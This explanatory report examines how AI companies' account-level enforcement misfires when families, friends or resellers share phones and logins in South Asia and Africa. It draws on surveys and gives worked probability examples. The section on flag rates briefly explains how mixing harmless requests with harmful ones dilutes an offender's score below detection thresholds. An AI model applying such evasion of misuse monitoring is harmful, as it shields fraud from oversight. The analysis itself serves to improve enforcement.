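# Shared devices and shared accounts as a blind spot in AI safety enforcement

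## How AI companies act against individual users

Companies that offer AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), forbid uses such as fraud, threats and the sexual exploitation of children. They search their services for violations and usually act against the account where they find one. They tell users apart by identifiers, meaning a login, phone number, device or internet address, and assume that each identifier belongs to one person. That assumption often fails in much of South Asia and Africa, where relatives, neighbours or workmates share a phone, number or login.

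In a hypothetical case, a family of four in a small town in Bihar, India, shares one smartphone and one ChatGPT account, which the father opened in his own name. The daughter uses it to revise chemistry, and the mother uses it to write to the suppliers of her tailoring shop. The son has started using it to draft text messages that pose as a bank and ask for passwords. A warning appears while he has the phone, and he dismisses it. Two weeks later, OpenAI closes the account. The daughter loses her revision notes shortly before her exam, the mother loses her letters, and the son signs up again on a friend's phone.

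The son is a missed offender, someone who broke the rules but whom the company's action fails to identify or stop. The ban on his parents and sister is a collateral penalty, a block, ban or freeze that also affects people who did not break the rules. Ordinarily, a company that bans on weaker evidence misses fewer offenders but penalizes more bystanders. With a shared account, it can make both errors in a single decision, as it did here.

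### From a flag to a ban

Software does the first screening. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April 28 statement mainly about violence, lists the tools: classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories such as "probably breaks this rule"; reasoning models, which work through a case in steps; blocklists; and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. This stage produces a flag, an automated signal that a message or a pattern may break the rules.

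OpenAI acknowledges that software may flag a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant. Trained staff therefore review the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate the case for closer review, or decide that the user broke a rule. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI says it aims to cut off access immediately, and it may also close the user's other accounts.

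It is less clear how often a person reads the conversation. The April statement presents human review as the step that follows a flag. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), which the company updated a week later, says only that its team "may review flagged content". The difference matters a good deal for shared accounts, because a human reader might notice that the person asking about covalent bonds and the person drafting bank messages do not sound alike.

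Short of a ban, OpenAI can warn a user, limit access to a product or stop the user from sharing particular content. It weighs the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. In its European filing for 2024, OpenAI gave uploading child sexual abuse material and repeatedly uploading other forbidden content as examples of offences that end an account. The company added a further step in October 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat by itself when someone appears fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens in several chats.

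Anthropic also appears to escalate from warnings to bans. On its help page about warnings and appeals, it lists repeated violations of its usage policy as one reason for a ban and says it warns users whose prompts it believes break the rules. For API customers (developers who connect their own software to Claude), warnings depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the customer's whole account, so violations count regardless of who commits them.

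Police referral is the rarest outcome. OpenAI investigates a small subset of cases more deeply and notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received them or how many led to charges.

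In one case that OpenAI pointed to, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only the queries, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection, as Rijo relays it, does not concern who typed the messages. In a household with one login, an investigator would need to establish that first, because a mistake at this stage means someone loses their liberty, not only their access to a chatbot.

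### Why companies look across conversations

The Brazilian accusation covered two months of chats, which is typical of what the companies say they look for. OpenAI argues that a message can look harmless alone while the pattern within a long conversation, or across several, points to something worse. For example, one user might ask on Monday when a local politician will next appear in public, on Wednesday about the side entrances of a hall, and on Friday how long the police take to reach that part of town. A reporter or an event organiser could ask any of these questions. A filter that judges each message separately would pass all three, and would probably be right about each one taken alone.

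User-level detection, which judges misuse from all the activity under one identifier over time, is meant to catch such cases. It also makes it harder to evade the rules by splitting a forbidden project into many small requests. Penalties that depend on past violations also require the company to keep a record of them. For violence, OpenAI's referral criteria allow for users who never spell out a target, a means and a time, so its staff have to infer the missing details from context.

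These are good reasons to look for patterns, and a company that stopped doing so would miss people it ought to catch. But a company can infer an intention from a pattern only if one person produced the pattern. If three relatives each ask a question on a shared account, their questions may look like one person's plan when none of them has one. OpenAI's statement describes reviewers who study content, context and behaviour over time, but it doesn't mention checking whether the same person wrote all of it.

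### One account, one person

OpenAI's account-sharing policy limits each account to the individual who created it and tells anyone else to sign up for their own. OpenAI gives three reasons. Sharing a login can expose personal and payment data, and the service adapts to one person's habits. The other reason bears directly on enforcement: "Multiple users on one account increases the risk of policy violations and misuse."

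OpenAI offers no figures to show that shared accounts break its rules more often, but the claim is plausible. More people using an account means more chances that one of them breaks a rule, and resellers have probably sold some shared logins to strangers. If OpenAI is right, shared accounts make up a larger share of the accounts it bans than of all its accounts, and each ban on a shared account affects more than one person. It would then follow from OpenAI's own reasoning that its bans regularly penalize people for what someone else did.

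Anthropic has a similar rule. According to ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms, Anthropic's API terms forbid customers to share their login details or make their account available to anyone else. On its help page about closed accounts, OpenAI lists sharing an account "inappropriately" as a possible cause of deactivation, but doesn't explain what appropriate sharing would be. The family in Bihar was therefore arguably in breach before the son used the account.

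Companies have good reason to hold one person responsible for each account. They cannot see who is using a device, and if blaming a relative were enough to lift a ban, any fraudster could use the same excuse. The rule is easy to follow for someone who has their own phone, number and email address. It is much harder for people who have none of these to themselves, and the policy does little to help them. OpenAI tells users they can use one account on multiple devices, but it does not discuss several people using their own accounts on one device.

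OpenAI's help pages address a second person using an account only when that person is an intruder. If OpenAI sees signs that someone has broken into an account, it may suspend the account temporarily to protect the owner. This procedure doesn't cover a daughter who uses her father's login with his permission.

Companies can more easily treat people individually when they hold separate accounts. Anthropic sometimes pauses a whole organisation because of unusual activity, and a member whose own account is in good standing then sees a notice saying so, with a button to request a review. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reports that, since July 2026, OpenAI has been notifying parents when it bans their teenager over violence, if the parent has linked the teenager's account to their own. Both arrangements depend on each person having their own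 login. If a household shares one login, there is no teen account to link, and the company cannot tell whether a particular member is in good standing.

### How many accounts, and for what

Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 650 people working eight hours every day. Anthropic does not say how many of these bans a person reviewed.

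The total is also nearly eight times that of the previous half-year, July to December 2025, when Anthropic reported 1.45 million bans (Anthropic, 2026). Before that, the figure had fallen from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025).

The 11.4 million total includes bans for breaching Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms and its supported regions policy, which says where people may use Claude, so it is not a count of dangerous users. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country can lose the account without having asked for anything harmful. In 2025 Anthropic described its bans as a response to usage policy violations alone, so the older totals may not measure quite the same thing. The wording is identical for the two most recent half-years, however, so it cannot explain the jump between them. Anthropic does not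 give a reason for the jump, but more users, waves of automated sign-ups or stricter location checks might each explain part of it.

The ban figure also counts accounts rather than people. A spammer who opens a hundred accounts appears in it a hundred times, while the family in Bihar would appear once. The family's ban would probably not count as a mistake. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the same period, but a reversal corrects a ban that the company should not have imposed, and under its rules it is correct to ban an account that somebody used for fraud. The statistics therefore omit the other people who shared the account.

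Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a breakdown of its worldwide bans by country or cause, which would help show where such cases are concentrated. OpenAI also doesn't publish a global total. Its *Trust & transparency* page covers government requests for data, reports of child sexual exploitation and regulatory filings. The closest thing to a worldwide figure by cause is the number of child-safety reports each company sent to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 and Anthropic sent 15,079, but neither company says how many bans accompanied them.

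The European Union is a partial exception, because its Digital Services Act, a law on how online services moderate content, requires regular disclosure. OpenAI sorts its actions in the EU by type of violation and type of restriction, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. But it groups warnings with suspensions and counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content, so the totals do not show how many people lost an account. Anthropic's European report covers eight months of 2025 and only some features of Claude.ai. Neither company's filing covers users in South Asia or Africa.

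OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to including the number of accounts it bans or the number of police referrals by country.

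## How people share phones, numbers and accounts in South Asia and Africa

The father in the Bihar example is the account holder, the person whose name is on an account, SIM card or bank account. His wife and children are co-users, the other people who regularly use that account, SIM or device. Families, friends and workmates share in several ways, and each way leaves different traces in a company's records.

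### What a company can see

| Arrangement | Example | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| Several people on one login | A family uses the father's ChatGPT account | One user with unusually varied interests |
| Several logins on one phone | Two sisters have separate accounts and take turns with the phone | Two users on one device, or perhaps one person with two accounts |
| Borrowed number | A woman without a SIM signs up with her neighbour's number | One user, whose number leads to somebody else |
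| SIM in a relative's name | A wife uses a SIM that her husband bought with his identity papers | One user with an ordinary number; only the phone operator has the husband's name |
| One person typing for others | A shopkeeper writes letters and fills in forms for customers | One user with dozens of people's problems |
| Split or resold subscription | Five students pay for one login | One user on several devices, sometimes in different places at once |

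People often combine these kinds of sharing. The daughter in Bihar could open her own account, verify it with her father's number and use it on the family phone. OpenAI would then have a separate record of what she wrote, but her account and her father's would share a phone and a number.

Individual penalties are hardest to apply when one person types for another. If a customer asks a shopkeeper to write a letter that turns out to be part of a fraud, the customer has no account and may never have touched the device. Banning the account would punish the shopkeeper and every other customer who relies on him, while the customer who requested the letter could go to another shop.

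### Borrowing, helping and checking

*Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) examines how women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh keep things private on phones that other people use. Of the participants, 103 came from India, 52 from Pakistan and 44 from Bangladesh, according to Sambasivan's later article from the same research, *Toward Gender-Equitable Privacy and Security in South Asia*. They included students, housewives, domestic maids, farm workers and bankers, and the team interviewed them in their own languages. The study is good evidence of how sharing works, but it can't show how common sharing is because the researchers did not draw a random sample.

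The women described borrowing, in which children, relatives, friends or colleagues used their phones. Families often treated a woman's phone as everyone's. The women also described mediated use, in which a more confident person operated the phone for them. For example, a daughter might search for a video and play it for her mother. Some relatives also monitored the phone, taking it only to check messages and apps. About half of the participants found monitoring acceptable as protection against viruses or unwanted attention, while the other half felt coerced.

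Borrowing and mediated use add other people's activity to an account. Monitoring mostly doesn't, but it affects what a woman is willing to leave on the phone. Sambasivan and colleagues identified five practices women used to keep some privacy: locking the phone, locking particular apps, deleting content, using private modes, and avoiding a technology altogether.

A lock on a chatbot app would keep a brother from misusing his sister's account if she could refuse to unlock it for him. If people who share an account routinely delete what they have typed, the account holder may find nothing in the history to explain why a company closed the account.

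Naveed, Naveed and colleagues (2022) interviewed 40 smartphone users from low-income areas of Lahore, Pakistan, in 2021 for *Ask this from the person who has private stuff*. Of the 23 women, 21 had a shared phone, as did 12 of the 17 men. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, so these proportions don't describe Lahore as a whole, but they do suggest that men share phones too.

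Most of this research concerns phones, and people who share a phone do not always share a login. Chakraborty and Garg (2025) address accounts more directly. In their ethnographic study of married women in rural India, the women avoided being visible online but shared their passwords and accounts. They were balancing a norm that they should stay out of sight with a norm that they should have nothing to hide.

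Helpers also come from outside the family. In *I Just Press Allow*, Popuri, Sanghi and colleagues interviewed 50 new smartphone users in and around Indian cities and found that many left privacy decisions to relatives or local intermediaries. Some depended on a shopkeeper to set up the phone. A helper who opens the accounts may also choose the password and enter a recovery number, and the user may then be unable to get back in without that helper.

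*The Evolving Landscape of Digital Inclusion in India* (Ganguly, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20.4% of Indian households that use digital services needed help from someone outside the household. Among those where nobody had any education, nearly one in three did. The figures come from a national survey of 47,473 households that the National Council of Applied Economic Research and the University of Maryland carried out between 2022 and 2024. "Help" could mean anything from advice to typing the whole request, so 20.4% is at best an upper limit on the share of these households that have an outsider type for them.

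Older people probably benefit most from help within the home. According to NCAER's *IHDS Research Digest* (2026), which draws on the same survey, 42.5% of Indians aged 60 and over have access to a mobile phone but only 9.4% use the internet. An older person who needs an online service will often have to ask someone else to use it for them.

### Why people don't just log out

Cost is one reason people share. In *Degrees of Sharing*, Walton, Haßreiter and colleagues describe teenagers who got by on 5 to 15 rand of phone credit a week (about $0.70 to $2.10 at the time) and swapped SIM cards between handsets to share it.

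The teenagers attended an after-school programme in Khayelitsha, a large, mostly low-income settlement on the edge of Cape Town. In 2010, twenty of them, aged 15 to 18, each mapped their seven closest relationships and answered 23 questions about what they shared in each. The maps covered 133 relationships. The teenagers shared phones in more than half of these, SIM cards in 20%, and passwords or PINs in 20%. They shared passwords mainly with romantic partners, but also with siblings and friends.

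Young people still shared phones even when they owned one. The researchers also surveyed 46 young people at the programme, of whom 94% owned a phone and 40% also shared someone else's. One 18-year-old explained that if you take another person's phone, "then you have to share yours too. That is law." Anyone who refused looked selfish or like an outsider.

Most of the teenagers first told the interviewers that they did not share their phones. They lent them constantly but didn't think of lending as sharing, so surveys that ask people directly whether they share phones probably undercount it. The study is small and predates cheap smartphones, so its percentages are a poor guide to South Africa today, though the obligation to lend seems less likely to be out of date.

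An obligation to share phones doesn't guarantee equal access to them. Walton and colleagues summarise earlier research in rural Uganda, where family hierarchies and anxiety about the secrets in phones shaped who could use them, and women were often excluded. A woman in that position has no phone to use, so she isn't a co-user, and a ban on her husband's account would affect her little.

In *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff*, Ahmed, Haque and colleagues (2019) tested an app for three weeks with 21 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, who shared their phones. The app had one photo gallery for others to see and another that stayed hidden. Earlier studies suggested that people did not use the separate user profiles some phones already offer because the profiles were hard to use, and because someone who logs out before handing a phone to a relative seems to distrust that relative or to have something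 to hide.

OpenAI's advice that everyone should have their own account is therefore harder for some households to follow than it appears. On a shared phone, separate accounts work only if people log out before they pass it on, and some families would take that almost as an accusation. Women may find logging out especially difficult. Ahmed and colleagues noted that women were often under more pressure than men to reveal private data, particularly to husbands, boyfriends and parents.

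People share in rich countries too, and for some of the same reasons. Naveed and colleagues cite a study of 99 American households in which devices and accounts that people called personal were often shared. They also cite Canadian research in which people left their phones unlocked because a lock felt awkward among friends. The difference is partly one of degree. Ahmed and colleagues call sharing incidental in American families and systemic in South Asia. Unlike the daughter in Bihar, an American teenager who loses access to a parent's tablet probably has another device.

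### Owning a phone and using one

Most large surveys measure phone ownership rather than sharing, though the two are related. According to GSMA's *The Mobile Gender Gap Report 2026*, 76% of women in South Asia own a mobile phone, and they are 15% less likely than men to own one. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 72% of women own one, and the gap is 10%. The gaps in mobile internet use are wider, at 25% in South Asia and 26% in Sub-Saharan Africa. GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, bases these estimates on modelling and more than 16,000 face-to-face interviews in 14 low- and middle-income countries.

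The gender gap in smartphone ownership across low- and middle-income countries is 13%, or around 210 million fewer women than men, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). The gender gap in internet use also tends to be two to three times wider in the countryside than in cities.

The ownership gap doesn't distinguish women who borrow their husband's phone every day from women who go without. It also doesn't measure lending, such as a woman sharing her phone with three children.

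India's latest official telecom survey is more useful because it compares ownership with use. It covered 34,950 households between January and March 2025. The figures below come from the Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025), except the differences, which are subtractions of those figures.

| Group | Used a mobile phone in the past three months | Own a mobile phone | Difference (percentage points) |
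|---|---|---|---|
| Rural women, 15 and over | 76.3% | 48.4% | 27.9 |
| Rural men, 15 and over | 89.5% | 80.7% | 8.8 |
| Urban women, 15 and over | 86.8% | 71.8% | 15.0 |
| Urban men, 15 and over | 95.0% | 90.0% | 5.0 |
| Rural women, 15 to 24 | 95.7% | 51.7% | 44.0 |

So at least 44% of young rural women had used a phone without owning one. Based on the totals in the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the *Comprehensive Modular Survey*, the gap between phone use and ownership is about 24 points for all Indian women aged 15 and over, compared with under 8 points for men.

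These differences do not measure regular sharing. They can include people who rarely borrow a phone, because one personal call in three months counts as use. They also miss some sharing, because the ministry counted a jointly owned phone as belonging to whoever used it most. A woman who shares a phone with her son but uses it 60% of the time appears as an ordinary owner. The ministry also counted phones registered in someone else's name as owned by the person who uses them, so some of the women counted as owners may have SIM cards registered to a husband or father.

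The number of phones in a home is another rough indication of sharing. Ganguly and colleagues found that the poorest fifth of Indian households had an average of 1.5 mobile phones, while the richest fifth had 2.9. Households in the survey had about 4.5 members on average, so if the poorest households are of average size, they have about one phone for every three people, including infants.

But over half of these poorest households have no internet access, so few can be using ChatGPT. Shared AI accounts are probably more common in slightly better-off households that are online but have fewer smartphones than people who want to use one.

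### Counting the people who share

The most direct national measure comes from the Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, and the market research company Kantar. They record whether internet users go online with their own phone or someone else's. In IAMAI's *Internet in India 2024*, the proportion using someone else's phone rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2024, when it was 24% in rural areas and 15% in cities.

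A year later the figure was 18%, and nearly 80% of these users were in rural areas, Telangana Today (2026) reported. The sample included more than 87,000 people in over 400 towns and 1,000 villages, according to Business Today's *India's internet user base tops 950 million* (2026).

Phone sharing has not clearly declined, even though more Indian women now have a phone of their own. NDTV reported from the National Family Health Survey that the share rose from 53.9% in 2019–21 to 63.6% in 2023–24. The most likely explanation is that many of the people who came online in these years did so on a relative's phone, so they went from being counted as non-users to being counted as sharers. If so, rising phone ownership will reduce sharing only once fewer people are coming online this way, and the drop in sharing in 2025 is too small to tell whether that has begun.

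*Life, Work, and Connectivity in the Times of SIM-Binding* (Jugiani, 2026) reports a far higher number from a survey of 3,600 consumers by CUTS International, an Indian consumer research and advocacy group. In that survey, 86% of respondents let family members use their phone or SIM for messaging apps. Of the primary SIM holders, 39% said they were far away when relatives used apps linked to their SIM.

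The 18% and the 86% measure different things. IAMAI and Kantar counted people who depend on someone else's phone. CUTS asked people with a phone or SIM whether relatives use it, which is closer to what an AI company would need to know about its accounts. The IAMAI figure can still give a rough estimate of how many phones are shared. Of every 100 internet users, 18 rely on another person's phone and 82 use their own. If each borrower uses one phone and no two borrow the same one, 18 of the 82 phones, or 22%, have such a borrower. This leaves out people who own a phone and also use a relative's, like many of the teenagers in Khayelitsha, so the true share of phones with more than one user could be well above 22%.

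The true figure is unlikely to be 86%, though. CUTS did not use a random sample, and 60.5% of its respondents said they travel abroad and use Wi-Fi or local SIMs there for messaging, a far higher share than in India as a whole. The question also covered both phones and SIMs, so it included relatives who have their own handset and messaging account but registered the account with the respondent's number. And CUTS was arguing against SIM binding, a rule that an app works only while the registered SIM card is in the phone, and frequent sharing helps that argument. The survey does support the more modest conclusion that sharing is common even among fairly well-off, well-connected Indians, and isn't confined to homes with a single phone.

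The 39% figure is weak for the same reasons, but it matters for enforcement because a company that suspects misuse of an account will tend to assume the account holder knows what happened. If he was in another city when his nephew used the account, he may not know.

Businesses also share accounts. In a separate CUTS survey of 600 small and medium-sized firms, 65% let several employees use the same messaging account for tasks such as customer support or orders. A firm that shares its WhatsApp account might well share a ChatGPT login too.

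### Why women and children are more often the co-users

In the 2024 IAMAI figures, 66% of the people who went online with someone else's phone were under 19, and 59% were female, although women made up less than half of all internet users.

Part of the reason is who pays for the phone. Naveed and colleagues cite figures for Pakistan in which 90% of men with a smartphone had bought it themselves, compared with 42% of women. Among female mobile users there, 29% named lack of family approval as the main barrier to using mobile internet, compared with 2% of men. If a husband buys the phone and decides who may go online, the accounts on it are likely to be his.

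Children depend on others even more. NCAER found that 65.3% of Indians aged 13 to 16 have access to a mobile phone and 37.8% use the internet. Many of them will probably first use a chatbot through a parent's account, particularly if they need it for school.

When a company bans a man's account, the bystanders who lose access will more often be his wife and children than other men. A woman can also be held responsible for what a brother or son did on her account, because families often regard a woman's phone as common property. She may be unable to prevent the misuse, since refusing to lend the phone would bring a penalty at home.

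### From shared phones to shared AI accounts

Applying this evidence to AI accounts requires an assumption about how phone sharing and AI use overlap. In 2025, 44% of India's internet users used AI, according to *India's Internet Users Hit 958 Million in 2025, Rural Growth Leads*. If AI use were equally common among the 18% who go online with someone else's phone, about 8% of Indian internet users, or some 76 million people, would be using AI on another person's phone.

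That estimate is unreliable. People who share phones are younger than average, which probably makes them more likely to use AI, but they are also more rural, which probably makes them less likely to use it. The 44% also includes features such as voice search, which often need no separate account. Even an accurate count of people using AI on borrowed phones would not show how many of them use the owner's login.

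The evidence for other countries is weaker still. In the Pakistan and Bangladesh studies above, researchers interviewed people about phones and privacy but did not select them at random. The research in rural Kenya that Popuri and colleagues mention is also about phone sharing and privacy. For Nigeria, GSMA's regional averages give some idea of how many people lack a phone, but little information about who uses whose account. None of these sources measures how often people share a chatbot login.

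A chatbot app normally stays logged in, so someone who lends an unlocked phone also lends the chatbot account. The borrower will find it easier to use that account than to log in to a separate one. But a basic account is often free, so a borrower who wants privacy can open one without paying. People may also guard their chatbot history more carefully than a messaging app they use for work. On balance, many AI accounts in these regions probably have more than one user, but phone surveys are not enough to estimate the percentage.

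Paid subscriptions are different because the motive to share them is money. If a subscription costs $20 a month, five friends who split it pay $4 each. Resellers make a business of this by buying a subscription, giving the password to several customers who don't know one another, and charging each a small fee.

Whether friends share a login or a reseller sells access to it, the company sees much the same pattern, with one login active on several devices, perhaps in several cities. Unlike friends, a reseller's customers can't ask each other who did what, and they may not know that the arrangement breaks the company's rules. If the company closes the login because one customer used it for fraud, the others lose a service they have paid for, and the fraudster can buy access to another login the same day.

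The number of people who buy AI access this way is hard to measure. Sellers have reason to stay quiet, and buyers who know about the rules have reason not to mention it to an interviewer. Prices also change quickly, so even a good estimate would soon be out of date. A cheaper plan or a free promotional year could remove much of the demand for split accounts in one country but not in another.

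## What several users do to one account's risk score and estimated age

When a company judges an account by its history, it combines what everyone on the account has typed. Depending on the method, this can make a household look much more dangerous than anyone in it, or much less. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the thresholds they use, so the thresholds and message counts in the examples below are invented. Real systems are probably more complicated, but they likely rely on some mix of counting flags, comparing them with ordinary use and looking for patterns, and sharing an account distorts each of these.

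### Counting flags

Imagine a company that bans an account if it collects three flags in a calendar month, and an account on which nobody has broken a rule. Every flag on it is false, meaning that software has mistaken a harmless message for a harmful one and no reviewer has corrected the mistake. Each person draws 0.2 false flags a month on average, or one every five months, and the flags arrive independently of one another. The monthly number then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur at random at a steady average rate. If an account draws λ flags a month on average, its chance of reaching three is:

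1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

The chance of a ban is about 0.11% a month for a single user (λ = 0.2) and about 8% for five people sharing one account (λ = 1). Each of the five is therefore about 70 times more likely to lose access than they would be alone, even though nobody is behaving any worse.

| People on the account | Average false flags a month | Chance of a ban that month | Multiple of one user's risk |
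|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.11% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.79% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.3% | 20 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 4.7% | 41 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 8.0% | 70 |

The risk rises this steeply because a ban requires three flags in the same month, and each additional user makes each of those flags more likely.

The account's risk depends only on its total number of false flags, so sharing raises the risk most for the most careful user. Suppose one of the five users averages 0.6 false flags a month, perhaps because he writes crime fiction, and the other four average 0.1 each. The account still faces an 8% risk. The novelist would have faced 2.3% on his own, so sharing makes his risk about three and a half times as high. Each of the others would have faced about 0.015%, so their risk is over 500 times as high.

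The most doubtful assumption is probably that five people type five times as much as one. People who share one phone each have less time on it. If each types half as much as someone with their own phone, the account draws 0.5 flags a month and its risk is 1.4%, about 13 times a single user's. If each types a fifth as much, sharing adds no risk of a ban, though a ban would still remove five people instead of one. Friends who split a subscription but have their own phones are closer to the original example.

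False flags also tend to cluster, because one innocent subject can set off the same classifier repeatedly. A student revising the chemistry of explosives might trigger three in an evening. In the extreme case where flags always arrive in threes, a single episode is enough for a ban. If the average stays at 0.2 flags per person, one user's monthly risk rises to 6.4% and that of five people sharing an account rises to 28%. Clustering makes bans much more common for everybody, but the shared account's risk is now only about 4.4 times the single user's, down from 70 times. If the company instead counted each burst as one flag, the risk for five people would fall to about 0.5%, but that would be roughly a hundred times the risk for one.

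The chance of a ban also depends on how long the company keeps flags. If the count resets each month, a single user with unclustered flags has a 1.4% chance of a ban within a year, and five people sharing an account have a 63% chance. If flags never expire, the figures are 43% and almost 100%, so three strikes with no time limit would be a bad rule even for people who don't share accounts or devices.

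Human review could remove most of the danger. If reviewers throw out nine in ten false flags before they count, the monthly risk for five people sharing an account falls from 8% to about 0.015%. This assumes that reviewers judge each message well even when it appears next to another person's, which is difficult.

### Hiding in the average

A company might instead look at the percentage of an account's messages that are flagged for breaking the rules. This protects an innocent household, because extra people add harmless messages along with false flags, so the percentage hardly changes. But if one person in the household is an offender, the others' harmless messages lower the percentage and make the offender harder to detect.

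If a man sends 40 messages in a month and 20 of them ask for help with a fraud, his own login scores 50%, and a company that acts at 10% would catch him. If he shares the login with four relatives who each send 90 harmless messages, his 20 bad messages are among 400. The account then scores 5%, and the company doesn't catch him even though his behavior hasn't changed. Two relatives would be enough to hide him, since their 180 messages would lower the score to about 9%.

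The example assumes that the software flags every bad message and no harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the relatives' messages, the account would score 5.9%, which is still too low. If it also missed some of the man's bad messages, the score would be even lower.

If the man sends all 40 messages in one evening, the account scores 50% for that day but only 5% for the month. A company could therefore catch him by measuring over shorter periods, but it would then be worse at noticing someone who spreads a project thinly over several weeks.

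Offenders can also deliberately mix harmless requests, such as ones for recipes, with requests for phishing messages. In a shared account, other people add harmless requests without any effort from the offender.

Combining the two rules doesn't solve the problem. If the company bans accounts that break either rule, the innocent household still faces its 8% risk, and if it bans only those that break both, the fraudster keeps his access.

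A provider could also judge each account by its worst conversation instead of its total. Relatives' harmless conversations would then not lower an offender's score, and an innocent household's risk of a false flag would grow only in proportion to its size. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of drawing a sufficiently serious false flag in a given month, a household of five would have about a five in a thousand chance. This method suits offences that a single message can establish, such as uploading child sexual abuse material, but not those that only a pattern across conversations reveals.

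### Two people's questions, one apparent plan

Sharing an account can do the most damage when risk is judged from patterns across conversations, because a mistaken inference can look well supported. For example, a married couple might share a login and live with the husband's elderly mother. The wife asks how many of her mother-in-law's sleeping tablets would be dangerous, because the older woman forgets what she has already taken. Two days later, the husband asks how farmland passes to the children if his mother dies without a will. Both questions are sensible, but they would look like preparation for a murder if one person had asked them.

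A reviewer might notice that one message mentions "my mother-in-law" and the other "my mother", and realise that two people are writing about the same woman. The reviewer might equally conclude that one person is asking about two women, and nothing on the screen shows which is correct.

Coincidences like this are more common on shared accounts. As a rough illustration, suppose one user in a thousand innocently asks the first question in a given month, one in a thousand innocently asks the second, and the two are unrelated. The chance that a single user asks both is about one in a million. On an account with five users, each question has about a five-in-a-thousand chance of being asked by somebody, so the chance that both appear is about 25 in a million. A three-part pattern would be about 125 times as likely as on a single-user account. If software has learned from single-user accounts that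 a combination is a one-in-a-million coincidence, it will treat that combination on a shared account as much stronger evidence than it is.

The real multiple within a family may well be higher, because relatives' questions are connected. The same illness prompted both the wife's question and the husband's.

Because OpenAI's systems can flag an account as a whole as well as a single conversation, unrelated messages have more opportunities to meet.

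Mixing several people's messages in one account can also make a guilty person look innocent. In the Bihar family, the mother writes to suppliers about orders and payments. Alongside hers, the messages in which her son poses as a bank might pass for a small business's correspondence. A reviewer who read only his conversation might judge it more accurately, despite having less context.

### What a chatbot remembers

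Chat memory can also mix together people who share an account. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude in January and February 2026. According to the non-profit's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), Claude keeps a background profile of each user, covering their work, personal circumstances, age and past conversations, and uses it to shape its answers. Users can read, edit or delete the profile.

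When several people share a login, a profile of "each user" describes all of them as one person. It might combine a woman's work as a tailor, a student's chemistry exam and a man's worries about his prostate. That is mostly harmless, but the profile also leaves out differences in tone, language and time of day that could have shown that the messages came from different people. A classifier or reviewer who relies on the profile for context may then attribute everything in it to one person.

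Age is the clearest example. In the tests, Claude repeatedly asked people their age and assumed that those who dodged the question were teenagers. When someone claimed to be an adult, Claude could store the claim in the profile. If a father truthfully states his age, his daughter may get adult answers on the same account from then on. She can also see or delete what Claude has recorded about him.

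This effect is limited because memory was patchy. Common Sense Media found that opening a new chat often cleared what Claude had picked up about a user's safety or age, even with memory switched on. Testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat could get information in the next that Claude had just refused them. That is bad for a teenager in distress who is the only user of an account, but on a shared account it at least means that one person's crisis doesn't always affect the answers another person gets. Anthropic has since replaced the models tested, so this may have changed.

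### Telling the users apart

Streaming services have had a reason to detect when several people use one account for longer than chatbot companies have, because a family that shares a television gets poor film recommendations. According to *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019), most recommender systems assume one user per account, but researchers have developed several ways around this. Some methods assume that different people watch at different times, and look for interests that go with particular hours. Others group similar viewing sessions and treat each group as a person.

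Session clustering on a chatbot would roughly work by splitting the account's history at long pauses, describing each piece by its subject, language, hour and device, and grouping similar pieces. On the Bihar account, it might separate afternoon chemistry questions from morning business letters. It would also make obvious mistakes. A teacher who plans lessons by day and writes poetry at night could look like two people, and if a phone changed hands without a pause, both people's messages would be treated as one session.

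*Guess Who Rated This Movie* (Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues, 2012) is one of the more informative studies for measured accuracy in detecting shared accounts. It uses only the star ratings for films on an account. The method assumes that a person's ratings follow fairly consistently from the features of the films, so someone who likes slow dramas tends to score them all highly. The software first fits one set of tastes to the whole account and measures the error in its predictions. It then fits two sets, assigning each film to whichever set explains the rating better. Two sets always fit at least a little better than one, so the software labels the account as shared only if the improvement exceeds a penalty for the added complexity.

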